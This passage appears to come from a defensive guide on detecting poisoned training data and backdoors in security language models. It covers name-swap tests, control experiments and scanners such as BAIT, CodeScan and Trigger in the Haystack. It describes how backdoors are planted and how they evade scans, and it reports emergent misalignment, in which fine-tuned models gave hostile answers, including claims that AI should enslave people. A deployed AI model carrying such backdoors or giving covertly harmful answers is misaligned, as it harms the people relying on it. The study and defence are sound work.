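Analysts can start with the about 350 examples that two kinds of detector both flag. If they find poison, they should look for what the poisoned examples share, such as a phrase, a contributor or a date, and search the whole dataset for it. This search can reveal poisoned examples that no detector flagged.

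The team should then count the flags for each source. Suppose the 50,000 examples include 1,000 from each of 50 sources. With the first detector above, a clean source has about 50 flags, give or take 7, while a source that contains all 250 poisoned examples has about 275. Even a poor detector could reveal such a source. At the rates that Improta measured for spectral signatures on CodeT5+, a clean source would have about 90 flags and the poisoned one about 138.

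This works only if the poison is concentrated. If the attacker spreads it evenly, each source has five poisoned examples and about 55 flags, and the extra flags are too few to notice. Flag counts also differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning. An archive of exploit code will have more flags than a set of manuals, so comparing a source with its own earlier releases or with others of the same kind is fairer. Analysts should also read a few random, unflagged examples from every source, in case the detectors all miss the same attack.

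Once analysts confirm that someone planted examples in a source, the team should remove everything that person could have written, whether or not a detector flagged it. That may mean removing an entire blog or, in a large public catalogue, just one contributor's entries or those written during the weeks when an intruder had access.

Training a model on a source alone is not enough to clear that source. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poison that has little effect until someone adds clean data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. Then they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The fine-tuned model never answered in German.

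The result changed when Clarke and colleagues mixed in 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction. The fine-tuned model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. They suggest that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model has no reason to link German to the name rather than to the task. The clean lists show the task without the name. They found similar effects with outdated bird names, which people had written, and in an image classifier. A trial run should therefore use the full mixture of data that the team plans to train on.

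Finally, the team has to measure what it loses by deleting examples. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 examples describe rare threats, and the detector wrongly flags 200 of them because they are unusual. If deleting the flagged examples reduced the share of rare threats the model catches from 80 to 50 per cent, and rare threats made up 1 per cent of the test set, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. SafeTune's screening left scores on a general circuit-design benchmark almost unchanged, but a loss of this kind might not show up on such a benchmark.

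Before screening, the team should set aside a test set of confirmed rare threats, grouped by type. It can then train one model on the full data and another on the screened data, and compare how many threats of each type they catch. If the second model catches fewer threats of one type, analysts should check the deleted examples of that type first and restore the genuine ones.

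## Telling a backdoor from an ordinary bias

Screening misses some poisoned data, so a team also has to test the trained model. Suppose a test shows that the model dismisses most malicious alerts from one user. An attacker may have planted that behaviour. Alternatively, the model may dismiss most malicious alerts from every user, or it may have learned from honest but unbalanced data that this user is harmless. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, and the published results of Karlsen and Eilertsen's alert-triage experiment can't fully do so either.

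### The experiment with Alice's alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen created 1,000 synthetic alerts about suspicious processes, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each had a user's name, a line of text and a label. A typical line was a report of a computer running Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. They also created 200 malicious alerts from a user called Alice and labelled every one benign. They added 100 of these to the original 1,000 and kept the other 100 for testing.

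They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on the clean dataset and on the poisoned one, holding back a tenth of each dataset for testing.

| Model | Training | Overall accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean alerts | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
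| Qwen3 4B | Clean alerts | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the attack created a perfect backdoor in both models. They emphasise that the poisoned models were far more accurate than the untuned ones, which is the comparison the team in their scenario would make. A team that also had a cleanly trained Llama would have seen that the poisoned Llama was 13 points less accurate.

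The clean models' results make the attack look weaker, especially for Qwen. The clean Qwen model already dismissed 71 per cent of Alice's malicious alerts, so the poison added only 29 points. The paper attributes the 71 per cent to difficulty with Alice's alerts, but the model may simply have missed most malicious alerts, whoever they came from. If 15 of 100 test alerts were malicious and it missed 71 per cent of them without raising any false alarms, its accuracy would be 89 per cent, close to the actual 86. The same calculation for Llama gives 97 per cent, and its actual accuracy was 96.

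### Another explanation for the scores

A model that labelled every alert benign would score about 85 per cent on the original mix. It would also dismiss all of Alice's malicious alerts, even though it had learned nothing specific to Alice.

The published scores fit this explanation well, although this is an inference from arithmetic and not a finding of the paper. A score of 82.7 per cent is impossible on 100 alerts, which can only give whole percentages. It does match 91 correct answers on 110 alerts, a tenth of the poisoned dataset. The untuned Qwen model's 17.3 per cent matches the remaining 19 out of 110.

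The untuned Qwen model called none of Alice's test alerts benign. If it called them all malicious, its 19 correct answers mean that 19 alerts in the test set were labelled malicious. A model that called every alert benign would then get the other 91 right, and both poisoned models scored exactly 91. A random tenth of the poisoned dataset would contain 15 alerts labelled malicious on average, and 19 is within ordinary variation.

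The table compares such a model with an invented one that has a real backdoor. Both would produce the two published figures.

| | Calls everything benign | Has a backdoor (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts labelled benign that it calls benign | 91 of 91 | 74 of 91 |
| Alerts labelled malicious that it calls malicious | 0 of 19 | 17 of 19 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Alice's malicious test alerts dismissed | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

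The second row would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught.

The evidence is mixed. If two models with accuracy near 83 per cent made unrelated errors on 110 alerts, they would get the same score only about 7 per cent of the time. Matching scores would be more likely if the same alerts confused both models. Llama's 13-point drop is also odd for a backdoor, since a model can usually learn a rare trigger with little effect on its other answers.

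On the other hand, the poisoned dataset should not have taught the models to call everything benign. Of its 250 alerts about malicious activity, 150 still had the correct label, so a model that ignored the names would have done best by flagging all 250. The clean Llama model also shows that the basic task was learnable. The untuned Llama score doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, because 18.0 per cent matches 18 out of 100 but no whole number out of 110. The two untuned models therefore seem to have been tested on different sets, although the paper describes both scores as results on the clean one.

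Whichever explanation is right, the accuracy of 82.7 per cent may include some successful attacks. If Karlsen and Eilertsen split the poisoned dataset at random, about ten of the 110 test alerts were Alice's malicious alerts with benign labels. Each one the model dismissed would count as a correct answer.

The difference matters because a team would soon notice a model that never flags anything, while a backdoor limited to Alice could go unnoticed for months. The team in the scenario expected its model to cut thousands of alerts to a few hundred, so zero alerts would have been suspicious.

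### Swapping the name

A name-swap test, adapted from the earlier renaming test for code, would separate the two explanations. The team changes only the user's name in each alert and compares the model's answers. The test needs confirmed malicious alerts that were not in the training data, and the team should change the name everywhere it occurs, including in file paths and email addresses.

As with code, the model may simply be responding to an unfamiliar name, so the team should try some replacements that are about as common in the training data as the suspect name and some that are rare. The users being compared should also have similar jobs. An administrative tool may be normal on a system administrator's computer and suspicious on an accountant's, so a model may be right to answer differently for the two.

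A clean control is a second model trained from the same base with the same settings but without the suspect examples. The next table shows the share of malicious alerts that each model would dismiss under different explanations. The first two rows use the published Llama figures for Alice, and the other figures are invented.

| Explanation | Control, Alice | Control, other names | Suspect model, Alice | Suspect model, other names |
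|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect model calls everything benign | 20% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| The suspect examples taught it to trust Alice | 20% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Both models trust Alice for another reason | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |

In the last row, the cause is in the base model or the rest of the training data, so the team should also run the test on the base model.

The two copies of each alert form a pair, and only pairs with different answers are informative. Suppose a team tests 100 alerts, each under two names. The model gives the same answer for 86 of them, dismisses 12 only when they come from Alice, and dismisses two only when they come from the other user. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the other 14 would occur about 1.3 per cent of the time.

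The result for Alice would be good evidence if the team had suspected her name beforehand. It would be weak evidence if the team had tested 500 users and picked the most extreme result, because about 25 harmless names would be flagged by chance at the 5 per cent significance level. The team should retest the suspicious names on new alerts.

It should also record the model's probability of "benign", because yes-or-no answers can hide a change. The clean Qwen model dismissed 71 per cent of Alice's alerts, so at most 29 per cent of the verdicts could change from malicious to benign. If the name raises an alert's probability of "benign" from 55 to 99 per cent, the verdict stays the same.

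Swapping names in benign alerts can also reveal a model that flags one user's harmless activity, whether because of a bias or because someone wanted to flood analysts with false alarms about that user.

The team can decide whether to deploy a particular model by testing that model alone. To find out whether the suspect examples caused the fault, it needs several training runs with and without them, each with a different random seed. Karlsen and Eilertsen report no repeat runs. A single pair of models can be misleading, because changing only the seed made a large difference to attack success in the *SilentCall* experiments.

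### What a clean result allows

Even a test without a single failure leaves room for a small failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still 5 per cent is roughly

p = 3 / n.

If a team swaps a particular name into 300 malicious alerts and the model wrongly dismisses none of them, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model dismisses fewer than 1 per cent of such alerts under that name. With 3,000 alerts and no wrong dismissals, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent. One wrong dismissal in n tests raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

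Small test sets give much weaker assurance. If a model caught all 19 malicious alerts in a test set, it could still miss up to 15 per cent of similar ones. The poisoned models dismissed all 100 Alice alerts, so their true dismissal rate for such alerts was probably at least 97 per cent.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the alerts the model will face. Karlsen and Eilertsen gave all their alerts the same structure and acknowledge that real logs are far more varied. A hundred alerts that differ only in the name of a process provide less evidence than a hundred from separate incidents.

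The limit also applies only to the feature the team tested. Three thousand clean results for "Alice" do not rule out a backdoor triggered by "Bob", a server name, or Alice's alerts on a particular date. Checking 500 users with 300 alerts each takes 150,000 queries and still covers only single names. Looking for a trigger that nobody suspects requires other methods, which the next section describes.

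### Unbalanced classes and sources

A model can favour one answer without having been poisoned. In the clean dataset above, 85 per cent of alerts were benign. When an alert's text gives no clue, the model minimises its training loss by assigning a probability of 85 per cent to "benign". With a cutoff of 50 per cent, it then dismisses every such alert.

In Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, a model that dismissed every alert would be about 90 per cent accurate. The team cares more about missed attacks than false alarms, but ordinary training weights every alert equally. The team can correct this by giving malicious alerts more weight in training or by flagging any alert with at least, say, a 10 per cent chance of being malicious. It should also report accuracy separately for benign and malicious alerts. A model that always gives the same answer averages 50 per cent across the two, whatever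 the proportion of malicious alerts.

Unbalanced sources are harder to distinguish from an attack, because they can make one name or place look safe. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 alerts from each of two offices. Analysts in the northern office closed 950 as benign, while those in the southern office closed 800. Server names reveal the office, so the model learns to favor "benign" when a northern alert is ambiguous.

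Swapping the server names would show that the model relies on them, but not whether it should. The northern office may really have fewer intrusions. To find out, analysts could relabel 200 closed alerts from each office without seeing where they came from. If 20 of the northern alerts turn out to be malicious and only two of the southern ones do, many of the northern labels are wrong. The northern analysts may have been overworked, or one of them may have been hiding an intrusion, but the model would learn the same thing in both cases.

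### Weaker safeguards after security training

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to dangerous requests. ElZemity and colleagues tested seven models with 275 attacks before and after training them on CyberLLMInstruct, their dataset of security instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15. The training made models more accurate on security questions, so a team that checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

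In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) repeated the work with a different testing tool, garak, an open-source program that sends a model adversarial prompts and counts its failures. They ran 14,395 tests on four models and averaged the results over five runs. They also trained a third version of each model on a reworded dataset, which kept the technical content but added warnings about misuse, legal limits and explanations of how the information helps defenders. The table gives failure rates for prompt injection.

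| Model | Before fine-tuning | After CyberLLMInstruct | After the reworded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

(The paper's text gives 77.5 per cent as the highest prompt-injection rate, but according to its own table that figure belongs to misinformation.)

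The same people built the dataset and ran both sets of tests, so the second study confirms the result with another tool but not with another team or dataset. The result still matters for alert triage, because attackers can write instructions into the logs that a model reads.

Models fine-tuned on CyberLLMInstruct became less safe across all the categories tested, with no particular trigger, so by the definitions used here this is a bias rather than a backdoor. Nobody needed to poison the dataset to produce this result, because it openly describes attacks.

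Mistral's failure rate in garak's "Data and Model Poisoning" category rose from 12.4 to 71.8 per cent, but this isn't evidence that its training data was corrupted. Despite its name, the category tests whether prompts can get a model to write toxic text or malware. It doesn't examine the training data, so a low failure rate wouldn't rule out a backdoor either.

The reworded dataset is a useful control because it shows that models can learn from much the same technical material without losing their resistance to prompt injection. It doesn't show which change helped, because another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the new version, and the answers also changed in length and style. After fine-tuning on the reworded data, all four models failed misinformation tests, which include false assertions and invented software packages, slightly more often than before fine-tuning. ElZemity and colleagues say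 that the rewording preserved technical usefulness, but the results they report for these models cover only safety failures and running time.

Neither study included a model fine-tuned on an equal amount of harmless text. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals (Fraser, 2025), so some of the damage in the table may come from fine-tuning itself and not from the descriptions of attacks.

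### Misbehaviour learned from insecure code

Training on flawed code can have a broader effect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues start from an experiment they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. The requests were ordinary, but every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment pointing it out.

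The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as advising something illegal or claiming that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o never did so. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up that treats the effect as an erosion of safety training, reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct in the first experiments.

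Betley and colleagues trained three control groups of models to look for the cause. The first learned from secure code, and the second learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. None of these groups showed similar misbehaviour. The third comparison is the most informative because only the request had changed. The researchers suggest that the misbehaving models learned from the apparent intention behind the answers, which was to give an unsuspecting user something harmful.

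This fault differs from the weaker safeguards in the previous experiments. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did the reverse. A test suite of only harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

The results are somewhat reassuring for builders of security datasets, because a pair in which a user asks for an example of vulnerable code and gets one resembles the harmless control. Answering a request for a working login page with a vulnerable one is closer to the harmful training data, and the triggerless poison that Improta tested had this form. But broad misbehaviour may not appear at the poisoning rates described earlier, because most of the answers in her training data were still secure, whereas Betley and colleagues' insecure dataset had no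 secure answers.

Fine-tuning on material other than code can also cause broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues cite other work that produced it with subtly harmful advice on medicine, law and security. Most of these datasets were at least partly synthetic. One study used incorrect answers written by people and also found broad misbehaviour, but much of it came with incoherent text.

The misbehaviour can depend on a feature of the prompt that nobody planted. When the researchers asked the insecure-code models to format their answers as Python strings, misaligned answers became more common in every model, including some that had shown no misalignment when they answered the same questions normally. An auditor who didn't know how these models were trained might think the formatting request was a planted trigger.

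The training data can help distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental effect. A format that runs through the whole fine-tuning dataset is a likely source of an accidental effect. A planted trigger usually appears in a small part of the data, alongside normal answers to similar prompts that lack it. Betley and colleagues also trained models with a planted trigger, which misbehaved only when the user's message contained it. A team should therefore ask its test questions both in ordinary prose and in the format it trained on, such as a structured alert for a triage model.

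A short trial run may not reveal the fault. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct models on either secure or insecure code, the two groups began to differ in measured misalignment only after about 40 training steps. Their coding had already diverged by then.

A misaligned model can also make another model misaligned through the training data it generates. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. They removed sequences containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. A security team that uses a model to write training examples should therefore test that model for misbehaviour too, because reading the examples may not reveal the problem.

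### Choosing controls

Each possible cause needs its own comparison. A team can hold everything constant except the factor it suspects and see whether the behaviour changes.

| Compare the suspect model with | If the behaviour disappears or weakens, a likely cause is |
|---|---|
| The base model before fine-tuning | Something in the fine-tuning |
| The base model fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless text | The content of the fine-tuning data |
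| A model trained without the suspect examples | Those examples |
| A model trained on the same examples with corrected labels | The wrong labels |
| Its own answers when only one input feature changes | The model's reliance on that feature |

For Alice's alerts, two more training sets would be especially useful. In one, the 100 added alerts would keep Alice's name but have the correct label, "malicious". In the other, they would keep the wrong label but come from 100 different users.

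If the second model also dismissed all of Alice's malicious alerts, the wrong labels alone would be the cause. If it caught most of them while the original poisoned model dismissed them all, the cause would be the link between her name and the label. Removing all 100 alerts can't separate these two causes, because it removes the name and the wrong labels together.

The controls should keep the dataset size and the number of training steps the same. When a team removes 600 suspect pairs, it can replace them with verified pairs of the same type. Otherwise, a change in the model's behaviour might come from having fewer examples of, say, phishing.

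A team that downloaded a finished model usually can't run most of these comparisons, because it doesn't have the training data. It can still test the original base model if that is public. The team in the opening case had been using the base version for months, so it could have run both versions on its old alerts and swapped the names wherever the two models' answers differed. The team would have found the problem with Alice this way if the old alerts included hers or if it tried her name.

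### When intent stays unknown

A control experiment can show that 100 wrong labels caused a model to treat Alice's activity as harmless, but not why the labels were wrong. An analyst may have believed that Alice was testing the company's defences, a script may have copied one mistaken verdict to all her alerts, or an intruder may have changed the labels to hide an attack. If the training examples are identical in each case, the resulting model will be too, so testing its behaviour cannot reveal which explanation is correct.

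Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model. Provenance records may show who set the labels, when, and from which account. If an automatic rule changed a hundred labels in two minutes, that suggests a software error, unless somebody altered the rule just before. Labels entered from an unfamiliar computer during a known intrusion are more suspicious. Even a clear pattern can have an innocent cause, and a careful attacker may make an attack look innocent by also adding wrong labels for other users.

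Attackers can exploit a bias even if nobody planted it. For example, anyone who discovers that a model rates northern servers as safe can route an attack through one. The team should correct the labels and retest the model whether the bias was planted or accidental.

Intent matters more when deciding how far to extend the investigation. If a tired analyst mislabelled Alice's alerts, the team can check the rest of that analyst's shifts. If an intruder used the analyst's account, every label, rule and test result that the account could have changed is suspect. If the records don't show which happened, the team should do the wider check, because a second planted behaviour might not involve Alice.

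## Scanning a finished model for unknown triggers

A name-swap test works only if the team already suspects a name. A team that buys or downloads a model usually has no training data to screen and no idea what the trigger might be. It can't try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion two-token combinations. Scanners therefore look for other traces that poisoning leaves in a model.

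Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files from behaviour the model has learned. Malware scanners can find the code, but they don't detect learned behaviour, which is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

The available scans depend on what the team can see:

- only the model's answers, as with many hosted services
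- the answers and the probability of each possible next token
- the weights, which let the team inspect the model's internal calculations
- a clean reference model, such as the original base model from a trusted publisher

### Feeding a model its own answers

The simplest scan requires only the model's answers. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and send the model's answer back as its next input. They repeat this up to ten times, stopping if an answer contains wording linked to an attack. With 20 starting prompts, a scan takes at most 200 queries and runs in minutes.

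The test used six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, fine-tuned to give malicious answers to eleven kinds of request, such as requests for login details. The scan detected five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 chains reached a malicious answer. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

Two of the 120 chains on clean models raised false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2, which had mentioned surveillance in harmless text. The backdoored version set off only one alarm, so the scan made the clean version look more suspicious. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same results, so it needs a test on other models.

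A more serious limitation is that 1,600 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. The loop puts the model's own text where a user's message normally goes, and the model tends to generate the kind of message that appeared there in training. When 80 per cent of those messages are triggers, it soon produces one. Hasan and Hossain did not test poisoning rates of 1 to 3 per cent, which they consider realistic, and warn that the scan could work much less well at those rates.

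### Searching for the attacker's answer

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the answer the attacker wants rather than for the trigger. It needs the model's output probabilities and about 20 harmless prompts.

It works because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If the attacker's answer starts with unusual words, most training answers with that start are poisoned, so the model learns to complete the attacker's sentence even when the trigger is absent. Suppose 100 poisoned answers and 50 clean ones start the same way, and the clean ones continue differently. The formula from the earlier alert example then gives the attacker's next word a probability of roughly 100 / 150, or 67 per cent.

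Shen and colleagues prove a more general result, assuming that the trigger and the attacker's answer occur only in poisoned examples. Suppose the answer has m tokens and the model gives all of it with probability α when the trigger is present. Given the first t − 1 tokens and no trigger, the probability of token t is then at least about

α^((t + 1) / m).

This simplified form of their bound leaves out a term that is tiny for a large vocabulary. With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is 0.78 for the last token and higher for earlier ones. The poisoning rate almost cancels out, so poisoning only a small share of the data doesn't hide the answer. Real models can fall below the bound when clean answers share some of the wording.

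The scan has five steps:

1. Choose a token and make it the first word of the model's answer to each of the 20 prompts.
2. Average the probabilities of every possible next token over the prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it to the answer. If several are close, look one step ahead and keep the one with the most predictable continuation. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, give up on this start.
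4. Repeat until the answer ends, then average the probabilities along it to get a score.
5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best score is high.

Looking ahead matters because an average over 20 prompts is rough. In one poisoned model, the attacker's sentence began "We have". After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 26 per cent for "are" and 17 per cent for "have", so a scan that always took the most likely token missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 68 per cent.

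Across 153 models and six kinds of attack, BAIT had an average ROC AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five earlier methods. This means a backdoored model nearly always scored higher than a clean one, but the false-alarm rate depends on where a team sets the threshold. Scanning Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, took more than an hour when BAIT looked ahead at every step. Looking ahead only when the next token is uncertain saves time.

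### Looking for repeated flaws in code

On code models, BAIT can both flag clean models and miss poisoned ones. A clean model that has just written "month" may go on to list January, February and March regardless of the prompt, which looks like a planted answer. A poisoned model may write the same flaw with different file and variable names, so no single token stands out. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that BAIT flagged 19 of 27 clean code models. Even when they supplied the correct first token, it recovered the attacker's code from only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

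Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code. It needs only the model's answers, but the team must name the weakness it is worried about and supply 20 unfinished programs, each cut off just before the line where that weakness could occur. CodeScan then goes through a vocabulary one token at a time:

1. It adds the token to each of the 20 programs and has the model write up to 60 more tokens.
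2. It parses each result, replaces names and values with neutral placeholders, and groups the results line by line according to their structure.
3. If one structure clearly dominates, it combines the most common version of each part into a single piece of code.
4. It asks another language model, GPT-5 mini, whether that code contains the named weakness. If so, it flags the code model as poisoned.

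Yan and colleagues tested 117 Python code models, 111 of them with about 7 billion parameters. The main tests covered three weaknesses: unsafe web templates, disabled certificate checks and programs that accept connections from any network. The attacks included CodeBreaker and TrojanPuzzle, with and without triggers, at poisoning rates of 1 to 5 per cent.

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models in the 7-billion-parameter group. Judging by the published precision, the code it recovered in three of them was not the attacker's. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models, or 7.4 per cent. At that false-alarm rate per weakness, a team checking a clean model for ten weaknesses would wrongly flag it about 54 per cent of the time if the errors were independent.

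Scans of poisoned models took 58 minutes on average for each weakness, compared with four and a half hours for BAIT. Scans of clean models take longer because nothing stops the search early. The tests allowed six hours per scan. In the cases where Yan and colleagues calculated the cost, GPT-5 mini fees were less than two cents per scan.

CodeScan recovered the planted code even at poisoning rates too low for the attack to work reliably. When a single model had three differently structured flaws that shared a trigger, CodeScan missed one, but the model rarely produced that flaw even with the trigger.

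### Extracting memorised poison

A team that has the model's weights can search for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies on fine-tuned models memorising parts of their training data. In its tests, backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples.

The scan first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes something like a training example. The researchers collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings, group similar ones, and take the pieces of text that recur in the largest group. They cut these pieces into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

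To rank the candidates, they put each one in front of a few simple questions and calculate

score = γA + δE + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the question. E is the uncertainty of the answer. D is the log-probability, under the new input, of the answer the model gave without the candidate. A trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then gives a different, more predictable answer.

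Finally, they try the ten lowest-scoring candidates on 24 other questions. If any candidate makes the answers much more alike, they flag the model. For code models, a candidate has to at least double the share of answers with security flaws, as measured by the analyser CodeQL. The scan involves no training.

In models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the method found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. It missed five fixed-sentence backdoors because the trigger either did not stand out in the leaked text or did not reach the final ten.

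The scan doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original triggers could activate backdoors. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

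Triggers without fixed wording are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about a series of novels. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The test used short samples and left out the rest of the scan, but the later steps can find a trigger only if it appears in the leaked text.

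### Comparing the model with a clean one

A team that has a clean reference model can give it and the suspect model the same input, then compare the probabilities they assign to each token in the suspect model's answer. If the suspect model gives "benign" a probability of 98 per cent and the reference model gives it 4 per cent, the ratio is about 25. A high ratio indicates something that fine-tuning changed.

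Fine-tuning is supposed to change answers, though, so correct verdicts can also have high ratios. The comparison also reveals a backdoor only when the input contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring real inputs than for a one-off scan. Hasan and Hossain list CleanGen as a method that needs a reference model, but the result they quote for it, an attack success rate near zero, measures prevention rather than detection.

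### Lessons from TrojAI

TrojAI was a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, to study backdoors, which it called trojans. It started work in 2020, and its evaluators tested detectors on models they withheld from the competing teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares two main approaches.

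Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that causes it. It needed more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

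Techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Results also varied between language models. BAIT had a perfect ROC AUC in one TrojAI round, but on three families of models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned, it detected 43, 77 and 92 per cent. Their own scanner detected 67, 83 and 100 per cent. (The BAIT percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models, not the 6 and 12 that the paper lists, so the comparison is approximate.) Both scanners therefore look better in their developers' own tests, and a buyer should expect lower detection rates on an unfamiliar backdoor.

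TrojAI also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts like a planted trigger, as with the northern office's server names in the earlier example.

Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection in large language models an unsolved problem because triggers can be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. They call traditional detection methods obsolete for such models. BAIT was designed mainly for backdoors that always give the same answer, so its perfect score doesn't refute their view.

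### Backdoors that escape

*Lethe* (2025) divides triggers into single fixed phrases, sets of phrases that must all be present, and triggers with no fixed wording, such as a topic or a sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) adds short strings spread over a conversation. The next table shows which combinations of trigger and answer each scan could find. It is based partly on the tests above and partly on how the methods work.

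| Backdoor | Feeding answers back | BAIT | CodeScan | The Trigger in the Haystack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare phrase, always the same answer | Yes, if the answer looks malicious | Yes | Only in code | Yes |
| Several phrases needed together, same answer | Unlikely | Yes | Only in code | Doubtful |
| A topic or style, same answer | Untested | In principle | Only in code | Doubtful |
| One rare phrase, answers in different words | If the answers look malicious | Doubtful | Only named code flaws | With a suitable way to score answers |
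| Any trigger, with the answer "benign" | No | No | No | Untested |

Triggers made of ordinary security terms are especially hard to find with the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues. A model trained on threat reports might leak "command and control" or a standard section heading hundreds of times. Those phrases could fill the largest group of leaked texts, while a trigger that combines two common terms stays in a smaller group that the scan discards. BAIT and CodeScan don't depend on the trigger's wording, so they could still detect the attack from an unusual answer.

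Varied answers cause the opposite problem. If a backdoor makes a model that analyses reports blame the wrong country in different words each time, BAIT has no fixed sentence to recover. Even knowing the harmful behaviour may not be enough to find its trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the backdoor did and searched for triggers based on meaning. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further so that it states its own trigger, but this is only an option for someone who can train the model.

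BAIT fails completely on models that answer with one-word verdicts. Its theorem applies only from the second token of the answer, and "benign" may be a single token. Counting the end-of-answer marker as a second token doesn't help, because a clean classifier also stops after "benign" every time. The attacker's target is also one of the classifier's two valid answers, so it looks normal in the output.

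Searching for memorised poison may also fail on such a model. If the training loss covers only the label, as it did for Karlsen and Eilertsen, training does not directly reward the model for reproducing an alert, so the model may have little poisoned text to leak.

### Choosing a scan for each kind of model

The older form of trigger inversion is the most promising for an alert classifier. Shen and colleagues explain that it suits classifiers because a scanner can try every possible label in turn. A triage model has only two labels. A team with access to the weights would take 100 confirmed malicious alerts and insert the same few random tokens into one field of each. It would then calculate which replacement tokens would most raise the probability of "benign", swap them in and repeat. A short text that reverses nearly every verdict is suspicious if the same search on a cleanly trained model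 finds nothing similar.

Searching a large language model for trigger tokens is slow and can get stuck, so a failed search is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The team should also try user names, server names and other values from its own logs, since an attacker could most easily use these as triggers. TrojAI included trojans in cybersecurity models, but none of the four scanner studies above tested a language model that sorts alerts.

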